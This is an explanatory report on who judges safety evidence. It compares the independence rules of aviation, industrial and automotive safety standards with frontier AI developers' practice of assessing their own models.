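# Who judges the safety evidence: independent assessment in safety standards and self-assessment by frontier AI developers

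## What it means to assess safety independently

In an independent safety assessment, people who did not build a system judge the evidence that it is safe. Their degree of independence varies, as they may work under another manager in the same company, for a different company, or for the state. The alternative is developer self-assessment, in which the organisation that built the system runs the safety tests and decides whether the results are good enough.

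Standards for industrial control systems, cars and aircraft call for more separation between developers and safety assessors as the possible harm grows. Developers of the most capable AI models mostly test their own models under rules they wrote, and judge the results themselves. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". This differs from engineering practice, but the difference is easy to exaggerate because engineering standards often accept an assessor from the same company if that person is outside the project.

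### Four jobs

Bringing a hazardous product into use involves four jobs: building it, testing it, judging whether the evidence is sufficient, and deciding whether to release it. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for checking things against requirements, distinguishes testing from "review", which means considering the test results and whether the tests were suitable and adequate. A conclusion on whether the product meets its requirements comes after review, and permission to use the product is a further step. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a similar step in aircraft engineering, where the finished safety argument supports a decision on whether to let an aeroplane into commercial service.

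An invented example shows what can go wrong when the same team designs a product, tests it and judges the results. A company makes a gas boiler controller that must shut off the gas when the flame goes out. Its engineers assume that a flame sensor either works or fails completely, and they write 200 tests on that assumption. The controller passes 198. The engineers blame the two failures on a loose wire on the test bench and ship on the promised date. Some years later, ageing sensors keep signalling a flame for half a minute after it has gone out, and gas escapes.

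Nobody in this story lied, but the tests relied on the same faulty assumption as the design, and the people who judged the two odd results would have missed their own deadline if they had decided differently. An engineer from another department could do the judging instead. She did not write the sensor logic, so she may ask what a slowly failing sensor does. The Friday deadline is not hers, so she has little reason to avoid rerunning the two tests. She could still overlook the problem. And if the project manager can ship the boilers before she has finished, her doubts will be recorded but won't stop the shipment.

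Aircraft accidents suggest that judging safety evidence should be at least as independent as testing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. They trace those accidents to requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. A second team that only reran the first team's tests would have passed those aircraft.

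### Parties, safety cases and frontier models

Under ISO/IEC's definitions, the engineer from the other department is still a first party because she belongs to the organisation that provides the product. An outside consultant who audits a company on its behalf and under its control is also a first party, since control matters more than employment. A second party has a user's interest in the product, as a buyer does. ISO/IEC also counts regulators as second parties because they represent consumers and the public. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. Writers on AI use the term more loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts government tests as third-party evaluations, and in this wider sense a third party is any organisation that is neither the developer nor its customer.

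Assessors in many industries judge a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal introduction of safety cases in Britain to the nuclear industry in 1965. They stress that a proper safety case grows with the system, from the start of development until the system is taken out of service. Engineers call a case "paper safety" if it only rubber-stamps a conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby regard complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of the method, which is a good reason to have someone other than the author review the case.

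A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Brundage and colleagues include models up to one year behind the state of the art, so a model stops being a frontier model as newer ones overtake it. A frontier framework is a developer's published policy for testing its models for severe risks and deciding how to respond to the results. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of frontier developers, says the typical framework first assesses what the model can do and then assesses the mitigations, meaning the safeguards against harm. Internal teams carry out both assessments, and third parties "can complement and support" them, so all four jobs stay with the developer by default.

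Few outside organisations do such work. METR, a non-profit, tests frontier models and has reviewed developers' own risk assessments. Apollo Research evaluates AI models mainly for deception. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government testing institute with more than 100 technical staff. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has considerably fewer resources.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

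Calling an assessor a first or a third party only partly describes how independent the assessor is. Software engineers developed a more detailed account for verification and validation, which check that a product matches its specification and does what its users need. The 2004 edition of standard 1012 from IEEE, the professional association of electrical and electronics engineers, distinguishes three kinds of independence (IEEE, 2005). IEEE has since published a newer edition (IEEE, 2025). NASA adopted the same three kinds in its software assurance standard.

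Technical independence means the checkers took no part in development. They form their own understanding of the problem and of how the system is supposed to solve it. Under the IEEE standard, they also use their own test tools, or check shared ones for errors that could hide errors in the software. This independence gives them a fresh viewpoint, which the boiler engineers lacked.

Managerial independence means that a separate organisation does the checking and chooses which parts to examine, which methods to use and the timetable. It reports its findings to the developers and to the managers of the whole programme at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first.

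Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the budget for checking, so a project in trouble cannot divert the money. NASA asks only that the checkers have the funds to finish their work, free of adverse financial pressure. They need not control the budget themselves.

An assessor can have one kind of independence without another. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a US committee's review of Space Shuttle software in the early 1990s, describes a clear example at the Johnson Space Center. The safety office there was managerially independent because it reported to the director of the centre rather than to the Shuttle programme, but the programme paid for part of its checking. Assessors can also be largely separate from developers within a single large organisation. For the Trident submarine programme, one US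 Navy laboratory wrote software and another checked it, which the committee considered the most independent arrangement. NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in an older version of its software handbook, likewise provides for the agency's own checkers to have funds and managers separate from those of the project they check.

IEEE grades five common arrangements on the three kinds of independence:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
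|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to the lead contractor | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably from outside the project | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
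| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the project | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

IEEE notes that regulations and other standards generally require the classical form where a software error could kill people or do great social or financial damage. Less separation also has advantages. The US Air Force told the Shuttle committee that the farther its checkers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers. Internal checkers already know the system, which saves time and money, but they face pressure from colleagues and tend to share the assumptions behind the developers' mistakes.

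In the table, "embedded" describes the developer's own employees, but in frontier AI an embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for a period, with access close to an employee's. This arrangement is closer to the integrated form, provided that the developer controls neither the evaluator's budget nor what the evaluator examines.

### Five questions for any arrangement

The classical form usually involves a powerful customer, such as a navy or a space agency, that orders the software, hires a second organisation to check it, receives the findings and can reject the product. A frontier model has no such customer. The developer pays for the model, owns it and chooses the release date. This leaves open five questions that a purchasing contract would settle: who chooses the assessor, who pays, what the assessor may see, who controls publication, and what follows from a bad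 finding.

Brundage and colleagues point out that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, because a company can shop around for a lenient one. Choosing the assessor also tends to determine which risks are assessed. If a developer hires only a cybersecurity firm, however good, no outsider will examine the risk of biological weapons. UK AISI lists freedom from conflicts of interest as a benefit of independent evaluation, and explicitly includes freedom from such conflicts in choosing which risks to examine.

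Paying evaluators a fee that does not depend on the result is a weak safeguard on its own, because an evaluator may still expect the next contract, or early access to the next model, to depend on a favorable report. The concern about access applies even to evaluators that take no money from developers. At the end of 2025, a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers funded most of the field. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund instead, which would weaken the financial tie between each developer and its assessor but would not resolve the concern about access.

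An assessor's access limits what they can conclude. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) observe that outside evaluators of frontier models often get limited access, information and time. Most have only black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. That is enough to discover that a safeguard fails. But to estimate the worst a model could do if its safeguards failed, assessors need a version without them. They also need internal documents and interviews with staff to check how the developer reached its conclusions.

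Developers often control publication through a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from an evaluator's public report. Redaction can be justified, since a full account of a test for biological weapons could help someone build one. But a reader of the public version cannot tell whether the missing passage was dangerous or merely embarrassing. Some evaluators, such as SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, have released reports on models independently of their developers. Older engineering practice offers only partial guidance, since the IEEE standard protects the checkers' freedom to report to the programme's managers but does not address reporting to the public.

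A body that certifies products can respond to bad findings by suspending or withdrawing its certificate, which stops sales where the law or buyers require one. Frontier developers have mostly taken part in outside assessment voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK and US institutes found safety problems in models before release and that the developers then dealt with them. This is good evidence that outside testing finds problems, but weak evidence of what would have happened if a developer had disagreed, because the developer still decided whether to release the model.

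### Competence is a separate requirement

An assessor can be independent in all these ways and still lack the competence to do the work. A tax inspector would be independent of the boiler company but would not think to ask about ageing sensors. ISO/IEC treats competence and impartiality as separate qualities. When an accreditation body vouches for an assessor, it attests to both competence and impartiality, meaning objectivity about the outcome. The Shuttle committee likewise wanted checkers who already knew the system or had the engineering background to learn it quickly.

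In frontier AI, the requirements of independence and expertise conflict. Many of the people with relevant knowledge work for the developers or used to, and many experts own shares in the companies that need assessing. Brundage and colleagues fear that banning all of them would leave too few qualified assessors. They estimate that probably a few hundred specialists work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, including those at government institutes. They would bar the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

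## From 1992: aircraft software and the certifying authority

Aviation authorities also have too few experts of their own, and they rely on two layers of checking. Engineers at the company that develops an aircraft's software verify work that somebody else wrote. A state authority, either the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides whether to certify the aircraft. The authority examines only part of the evidence, and the FAA delegates much of that work to engineers whom manufacturers employ or hire.

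### Design assurance levels and their objectives

RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, published its guidance on airborne software, DO-178B, in December 1992. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes it as a complete rewrite of the 1985 version. DO-178B grades software by the worst effect that faulty behaviour could have on the aircraft, and its tables list the objectives for each grade. DO-178C followed in December 2011, mainly with corrections and clarifications. EUROCAE, RTCA's European counterpart, publishes the same text as ED-12C. Following DO-178C is the usual way to satisfy the authorities, but an applicant may propose another way.

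The grades are called design assurance levels. The manufacturer finds the level through a safety assessment of the whole system, which comes before the software guidance applies. An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for instance that the source code complies with its requirements. For some objectives, the person who checks the result must not be the person who produced the work. These are the usual counts for DO-178C:

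| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, gives higher figures for the last column of the table. Its *DO-178C Guidance* has 33, 21, 8 and 5 for levels A to D, each three more than in the table. Holloway and Graydon's detailed reconstruction supports the lower figures. It lists 13 verification objectives that need independence at level B: ten for requirements, code, data files and tests, and three for test coverage. Five quality assurance objectives need independence at levels B and C, which brings the level B total to 18. At level D it lists two, both for quality assurance, which also matches the table. DO-178C has three objectives for dealing with the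 certifying authority that apply at all four levels, and Rapita may have counted those as needing independence.

At levels C and D, independent staff check only that the team followed its plans and procedures. At levels A and B, someone independent must also check the technical work, a difference the counts do not show.

*Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, by LDRA, another seller of testing tools, summarises how the official companion to DO-178C explains independence. A verifier must be someone other than the developer of the item under review, or a tool that does an equivalent check. Quality assurance staff also need the authority to get problems corrected. But the verifier can work for the same company and report to the same manager as the developer. IEC 61508, the main standard for industrial control systems, calls for a separate department or organisation when the risk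 is higher. In the IEEE's terms, DO-178C requires some technical independence for verifiers but leaves managerial and financial independence to the company.

### One level A requirement from author to verifier

A thrust reverser redirects an engine's thrust forwards to slow an aeroplane after landing. Suppose a reverser opening in flight could destroy the aeroplane, so the software that unlocks it is level A. The system requirement is that the reverser must stay locked in the air. A software engineer turns this into a high-level requirement that the software unlock the reverser only if the left wheels are on the ground, the right wheels are on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse thrust. A colleague who did not write this requirement checks that it complies with the system requirement, is accurate and is consistent with the other high-level requirements.

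A designer then writes low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to program from. They might state how long a wheel sensor must report contact before the software accepts it. Someone other than the designer compares them with the high-level requirement. A programmer writes the code, and someone else compares it with the low-level requirements. The programmer is also not allowed to write the tests for those requirements. According to LDRA, the programmer may write tests for the high-level requirements, because several people usually work on those requirements together.

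Suppose the programmer typed "left or right" where the requirement has "left and right", and the code reviewer missed it. The tester runs two cases. The reverser unlocks when all three conditions are true and stays locked when all three are false. Both results are correct. The two cases also achieve decision coverage, which is all that Level B requires, because they make the decision in the code come out both true and false.

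Level A adds a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. To show this for the left wheels in the faulty code, the tester needs a case in which the pilot has selected reverse thrust and only the left wheels are on the ground. The reverser should stay locked, but the program unlocks it, which exposes the mistake. For three conditions joined by "and", four of the eight possible combinations are enough if chosen well. Someone independent must confirm that the tests achieved this coverage.

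Finally, quality assurance staff check that the team followed its approved plans. The company must list any unresolved problems in the summary it submits to the authority, so a manager who overrules a verifier has to do so on the record.

All these checks compare one piece of work with the piece before it, so they can miss an error in the system requirement at the top. Perhaps nobody considered a gentle touchdown on one side, after which the reverser stays locked when the pilots need it. The software would be correct, but the aeroplane would still run off the runway. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C ensures a correct implementation of whatever requirements the software team receives, including bad ones. The checks also depend on the software being assigned the right level. If the safety assessment wrongly put the reverser software at level D, every independent technical check in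 this example would become optional. Both weaknesses fit the accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, in which the fatal errors lay in the requirements and the analysis of hazards.

The thresholds rest on professional judgement. According to Holloway and Graydon, the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the reasons for them, and even less on why an objective belongs at one level rather than another. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* partly defends such judgement, arguing that the social process that produces a standard, and the skills that develop around it, may support a judgement better than a solitary safety case can. The paper cites the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in 2006. An independent review found its safety case worthless. DO-178C is therefore good evidence of what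 experienced engineers were willing to rely on, but it does not measure how much independence a given risk requires.

### How deeply the authority looks

DO-178B described how a company should deal with the certifying authority but did not set criteria for the FAA's own oversight, according to an FAA notice of August 2000 listed in GlobalSpec's catalogue. The FAA developed its own practice of four "stage of involvement" reviews, covering planning, development, verification and final certification. In 2017, it deleted part of the chapter on reviews in its *Software Approval Guidelines* "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews".

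Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the number of reviews depends on the project and can be zero. Reviewers work mainly by sampling. For example, they might follow the reverser requirement through the design, the code and the test cases to the test results. They can do this remotely, but a visit also gives them access to the developers, their tools and the test equipment.

The 2018 guidelines include optional worksheets for deciding how closely the certifying authority should examine a project. One uses only the software level, and assigns low involvement to a level D project and medium or high involvement to a level A project. Another scores the project on 25 criteria, such as the developer's experience, its record of software problems and the novelty of the design, and a higher score means less scrutiny. The maximum is 212 points. A level A project needs more than 130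 to move from high to medium involvement, and it cannot reach low involvement at any score.

EASA calls its equivalent the level of involvement. Under Part 21, the EU's rules for certifying aircraft, the applicant divides its compliance work into groups, and EASA decides how much of each group to check. It considers how likely a failure to comply is to go unnoticed and how much that failure would affect safety. EASA checks more when the work is novel, complex or critical, and less when the applicant has a good record in the field. It relies on the applicant's own declaration of compliance for work it chooses not to examine.

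Both authorities therefore look less closely at companies with a good record. Because they have few staff, this is a sensible way to focus on where errors are most likely. But an experienced company may be doing something harder than it has done before, so both authorities also consider novelty and complexity.

### Designees and company units

US law allows the FAA to delegate findings to private individuals. A designated engineering representative is an engineer whom the FAA authorises to approve technical data on its behalf. Some work for a manufacturer and approve data only for that employer. Others are consultants whom applicants hire and pay. Under the 2018 guidelines, designees may carry out the FAA's software reviews, both at a desk and on site, and approve the software version used in official tests.

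Organization Designation Authorization, introduced by an FAA rule in 2005, extends delegation from individuals to companies. The manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to make findings for the FAA. The unit's members depend on the manufacturer for their salaries and careers, but they answer to the FAA for their findings. After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the best-known failure of this kind of delegation, Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for these units. The law also forbids supervisors at makers of large aeroplanes from interfering with unit members' work.

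EASA approves the manufacturer's design organisation as a whole and has no direct counterpart to the individual designee. To be approved, the organisation must include an independent check of its own demonstrations of compliance. Compliance verification engineers employed by the company do this checking and sign the documents. EASA supervises the organisation rather than each engineer.

The case for delegation is that the people who understand a new flight control system best are usually working on it or near it. The FAA could not hire enough of them to replace its designees, and proposals to use designees for AI rely on the same reasoning. But designees have conflicting loyalties. The FAA's worksheet gives up to ten points for a designee's "authority, autonomy, and independence" and up to ten for management's support of designees. A designee with no autonomy scores zero for the first item,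 which moves the project towards closer FAA scrutiny but does not disqualify the designee. The qualities of the designees can contribute 55 of the 212 points, so a manufacturer with trusted designees gets fewer reviews by the FAA itself. This gives the FAA fewer chances to monitor designees, which is one stated purpose of its reviews.

### The five questions in aviation

The manufacturer chooses its verifiers and selects the members of its delegated unit, now subject to the FAA's approval. However, only the FAA issues US certificates, so a company that finds it too strict cannot go to another agency for one.

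The people who examine most of the evidence also have little financial independence, while the officials who can overrule them have much more. The manufacturer pays the verifiers, the designees and the unit's members. The FAA's own staff are paid mainly from public money. EASA charges applicants fees, but a manufacturer that dislikes a finding cannot take its business elsewhere.

One of aviation's strengths is the access it gives reviewers. US regulations require an applicant to allow any inspection or test that the FAA considers necessary to establish compliance. Reviewers can read requirements, code and test records, interview the engineers and watch tests. The developer has no right to refuse, so when reviewers see only a sample, it is usually because they are short of time and staff.

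Software reviews contain trade secrets, and the authorities do not normally publish them, so passengers have to trust the certificate. Aviation therefore offers no precedent for the public reports that outside evaluators write about frontier models.

Aviation differs most from frontier AI in the consequences of a bad finding. A new airliner cannot enter commercial service without a type certificate, the authority's approval of its design. The authority can withhold the certificate until the manufacturer fixes the problem, and can order changes or ground the fleet if a problem appears later. This power also protects the company's own verifiers, because a manager who ignores their doubts risks having the authority refuse the certificate. The protection is weaker where the authority has delegated the finding to the company.

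### Machine learning and the independence rules

In the reverser example, every independent check compared one readable document with another. A neural network cannot be checked this way, because it learns its behaviour from data and no line of code in it corresponds to "both sets of wheels are on the ground". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA by SAE International and EUROCAE, says that people cannot directly understand the design of a learned model or trace its details to the functions it should perform. The two standards bodies had already concluded that existing standards were inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems, according to Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*.

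Engineers still want to use machine learning in aircraft. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and predicting optimal flight paths as problems that conventional engineering cannot readily solve.

SAE International and EUROCAE are working on a joint standard for such systems, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. A first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's page for the working group, WG-114, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The group's chairs come from Airbus and Thales. Aviation manufacturers have long helped write the rules for their own products, but the authorities decide whether to accept those rules.

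The draft presented in August 2025 covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. It also stops at level C, so developers cannot use it for a learned component that the safety assessment assigns to level A or B. The committee attributes this limit to caution about a new technology. The limit also leaves the hardest question about independence unaddressed, because DO-178C requires independent technical verification only from level B upwards. At the levels the draft covers, conventional software needs only independent quality assurance. Conventional software around the model remains subject to DO-178C, including its independence rules.

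EASA is writing regulations in parallel. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, sets general requirements for trustworthy AI, and a second will adapt them to particular areas of aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. In June 2026, EASA also proposed extending its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to systems that may operate with little or no human intervention.

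EASA has chosen limits similar to those in the draft standard. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says it will at first restrict how critical an AI system's function can be, and will not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants AI systems to meet the same standards as any other aircraft system and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work. EASA's restrictions postpone much of this dispute by keeping learned components out of the functions where a failure would be worst.

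EASA does apply the idea of independent verification to AI tools that companies use in their own safety work. In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Under the proposal, a company that relies on the output without such a check should qualify the tool to a standard that matches the risk. EASA also suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what "may need independent assessment", which leaves open the possibility that a regulator will need outside help to judge a learned system.

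## 1998 to 2018: IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 tie the assessor's independence to the risk

DO-178C applies its independence requirements to individual checks, such as comparing code with its requirements. The standards for industrial control systems and cars also provide for an assessor who judges whether the whole system is safe enough, and they specify how separate the assessor must be from the developers. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published IEC 61508, the industrial standard, in 1998 and revised it in 2010. ISO 26262 adapted its approach to cars in 2011, and a second edition followed in 2018.

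Both standards deal with functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly. It includes a sensor that detects dangerous pressure in a chemical reactor and the controller and valve that respond, but not a blast wall around the reactor. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, describes how programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s in plants that had relied on electrical relays. Many engineers objected that they could see how a relay circuit behaved, whereas a software fault could stay hidden until some rare condition triggered it. IEC 61508 set out what engineers had to do before they could rely on software.

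The standard grades each safety function by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only in an emergency, SIL 1 means it fails between once in 10 and once in 100 emergencies. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function fails at most once in 10,000 emergencies.

### What the assessor examines

Clause 8 of the standard's first part requires a functional safety assessment. *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group called the 61508 Association, distinguishes this assessment from verification, validation and audit. Verification and validation compare the work with its requirements, and an audit checks whether people followed the procedures. The assessor uses the results of all three and also judges whether the requirements were complete and strict enough.

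This scope is wider than that of DO-178C, which takes the system requirements as given. The association cites a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive that traced almost half of serious control system incidents to specification errors. The study covered only 34 incidents, but aircraft accidents suggest a similar pattern.

Clause 8 entitles assessors to speak to everyone involved in the work and to see all relevant information and equipment. It sets one firm deadline, which is that an assessment must take place before the hazard exists. For a chemical plant, this means before start-up. IEC 61511, the version of the standard for the process industries, suggests five stages:

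1. after the hazard analysis and the safety requirements;
2. after the design;
3. after installation and validation;
4. after some experience of operation;
5. after a modification, or before the owner takes the system out of service.

According to the 61508 Association, many operators plan only the third, just before start-up, when mistakes in the design have become expensive to correct.

Lundteigen estimates that an assessment takes one or two people a few days of preparation and a day or two on site. They spot-check the main documents and interview the staff, so they examine only a sample of the evidence, as aviation authorities do in their reviews.

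An assessment ends in a recommendation for acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection, which Nunns explains in *The art of assessing functional safety through the supply chain*. Acceptance means enough evidence shows that the system meets the relevant requirements. Qualified acceptance means some evidence is missing and the team must supply it; in the earlier stages, the team agrees a date with the assessor. The gap need not materially affect safety, and often a client has failed to review and approve a key document. Rejection means the assessors seriously doubt that the system is safe enough and must reassess it after the team has dealt with the problem.

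Assessors have less control over their work than the IEEE's classical checkers, who choose what to examine. The managers responsible for the project must approve the assessment plan before the work starts. In the 61508 Association's suggested procedure, a member of the project team also gathers the evidence for the assessor. The assessor's right of access partly makes up for this, because an assessor who distrusts the selection can ask for more evidence.

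Practitioners also differ on how closely assessors should work with the team. The association describes assessment as collaborative and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive team may need to be less critical and more helpful. Nunns, who works for the engineering company ABB, warns that assessors can be drawn into discussions of project deadlines and costs. He recommends a written code of conduct under which assessors give advice only if it cannot compromise their independence. His approach seems better for high-risk systems, because an assessor who helps design a correction will later have to judge it.

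### Person, department or organisation

Part 4 of IEC 61508 defines three degrees of independence. *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003) includes the first two in its recommendations for American mines.

- An independent person is separate from the activities under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them.
- An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for those activities.
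- An independent organisation is separate from the responsible organisations in its management and other resources.

All three definitions refer to a specific phase of the work. An engineer who helped with the hazard analysis could therefore count as independent when assessing the software, if she had no part in writing it.

Two tables in clause 8 set the minimum degree of independence. One bases it on the worst consequence of a failure and covers early phases such as hazard analysis and late ones such as installation, operation and modification. The other bases it on the SIL and covers the detailed specification, design and programming of the safety system.

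| Minimum independence of the assessor | Worst consequence (early and late phases) | SIL (design and programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Minor injury | SIL 1 |
| Person or department | Serious permanent injury, or one death | SIL 2 |
| Department or organisation | Several deaths | SIL 3 |
| Organisation | Very many deaths | SIL 4 |

A hazard that could kill several people does not always require a SIL 3 function, because a blast wall or relief valve may already have removed much of the risk. The tables are also separate because the SIL is a result of the hazard analysis, and it would be circular to use it to decide who may judge that analysis.

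The middle rows each offer two options. Clause 8 lists four factors that favour the stricter one: lack of experience with a similar design, greater complexity, a more novel design and more novel technology. There is no formula for weighing them, but whoever makes the choice should record the reasons. The factors have no effect in the top and bottom rows. However novel or familiar the design, a SIL 1 function needs assessment only by an independent person, and a SIL 4 function needs assessment by an independent organisation.

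Experience counts here only if it is with a similar design. A good general record, which earns points on the FAA's worksheet, would not by itself justify the more lenient option.

Companies that sell assessments tend to stress the stricter option. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) warns that an arrangement acceptable at SIL 2 may not be acceptable at SIL 3, and that companies often notice this only after their assessors have become part of the project team. An independent person is indeed enough at SIL 2 but not at SIL 3. The article then offers Intertek's services as an independent organisation for SIL 3 and above, but an independent department can still be sufficient at SIL 3. *Functional Safety Assessments* by Yokogawa, which also sells assessments, confirms this but describes an independent organisation as preferable.

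### A SIL 3 shutdown function in a chemical plant

Suppose a company is building a reactor in which a loss of cooling could raise the pressure until the vessel bursts and kills several people in the control building. Its engineers expect to lose cooling once in ten years, and the company will tolerate at most one burst in 20,000 years. An automatic shutdown function can therefore fail at most once in every 2,000 losses of cooling. That rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, so the function is SIL 3.

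The function consists of pressure sensors, a safety controller and a valve that cuts off the feed. The hazard analysis, installation and operation fall in the third row of the table because a failure could kill several people, and the design and programming fall there because the function is rated SIL 3. The company therefore needs an independent department or an independent organisation to assess every phase, and an engineer from another project in the same department would not be independent enough.

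If the company has built ten such reactors with the same controller and valves, it can reasonably choose an independent department and write down why. All four factors favour an independent organisation if the chemical process is new, the company has never used this type of controller, and its staff have written a complicated program for it.

Suppose the hazard analysis shows that the valve must close within eight seconds, but someone has written "ten seconds" in the safety requirements. The designers choose a valve that takes nine seconds, and the testers time it and pass it because it meets the written requirement. An assessor who compares the requirements with the hazard analysis at the first stage would catch the mistake before anyone bought a valve. The 61508 Association lists required response speed among the points that assessors commonly find poorly specified.

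At the second stage, the assessor looks at the design. Suppose it has two pressure sensors in case one fails, but both connect to the same input card, so one faulty card would disable both. The sample checklist in Lundteigen includes a question about this kind of shared failure. At the third stage, the assessor checks that the tests are complete, the operators have been trained and the team has resolved the earlier findings. Missing training records might lead to a qualified acceptance, but a valve that still took nine seconds should lead to rejection.

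A rejection does not physically or legally prevent the company from starting the reactor, because IEC 61508 gives the assessor no power over the plant. But the association points out that most developed countries have workplace safety laws that severely punish negligent owners, and that a company that ignored a rejection would have created strong evidence against itself. This deterrent is weaker than an aviation authority's power to withhold a certificate, and it works mainly through fear of what would follow an accident.

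The two tables can also require different levels of independence. If the reactor contained a toxic gas that could kill very many people in a nearby town, the assessor of the hazard analysis, installation and operation would have to come from an independent organisation. An independent department could still assess the design of the SIL 3 shutdown function.

### In-house organisations and the looser rule for process plants

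An independent organisation can be part of the same company. Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* reproduces a note from clause 8 that allows a company to use its own staff if they belong to an internal organisation that is skilled in risk assessment and safety-related systems, and that is separate from the main developers in its management and other resources. Under the same note, a small company may have to hire outsiders even where the tables require only an independent person or department, because everyone competent has worked on the project.

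A large chemical group could therefore use a central safety organisation with its own managers and budget to assess a SIL 4 function. In the IEEE's terms, that organisation could have technical and managerial independence and a good deal of financial independence. It would still be a first party under ISO/IEC's definitions.

In practice, the reactor in the example would probably fall under IEC 61511, which plant owners and system integrators use. Its rule is much looser. The assessment team must include at least one senior, competent person who was not involved in the project's design or, for assessments during operation, in running and maintaining the safety system. Nunns notes that this requirement is the same whatever the possible consequences or the SIL. A team mostly of the project's own engineers could therefore assess the SIL 3 shutdown function if it included one such person.

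One partial justification is that process plants mostly assemble their safety systems from certified devices. Manufacturers develop these under IEC 61508, and an outside body often certifies them, so someone independent has often examined the controller before the plant owner buys it. But the certificate covers only the controller, so it would not show that a particular reactor needs a valve that closes in eight seconds.

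Lundteigen reports that an external company often carries out the assessment, so common practice is stricter than the rule. The rule has not changed recently. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the current set of IEC 61511 documents, still contains the first part from 2016 with an amendment from 2017.

### ISO 26262 and the degrees I0 to I3

ISO 26262 grades a hazard by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could arise, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. The result is an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

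The second part of the standard provides for three kinds of independent check, called confirmation measures. In a confirmation review, someone reads a key document, such as the hazard analysis or the safety case, and judges whether it is convincing. In a functional safety audit, someone examines whether the team carried out the required processes. In a functional safety assessment, someone judges whether the system as a whole is safe enough and recommends acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection.

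A code from I0 to I3 expresses how independent the person must be:

| Degree | Is the check mandatory? | Who may carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | No, but recommended | Someone other than the author of the work |
| I1 | Yes | Someone other than the author of the work |
| I2 | Yes | Someone outside the team, with a different direct superior |
| I3 | Yes | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

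The degree depends on both the check and the ASIL. These are the requirements for four of the checks:

| Check | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the hazard analysis | I3 | I3 | I3 | I3 |
| Review of the plan for integration and testing | I0 | I1 | I2 | I2 |
| Functional safety audit | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |
| Functional safety assessment | No requirement | I0 | I2 | I3 |

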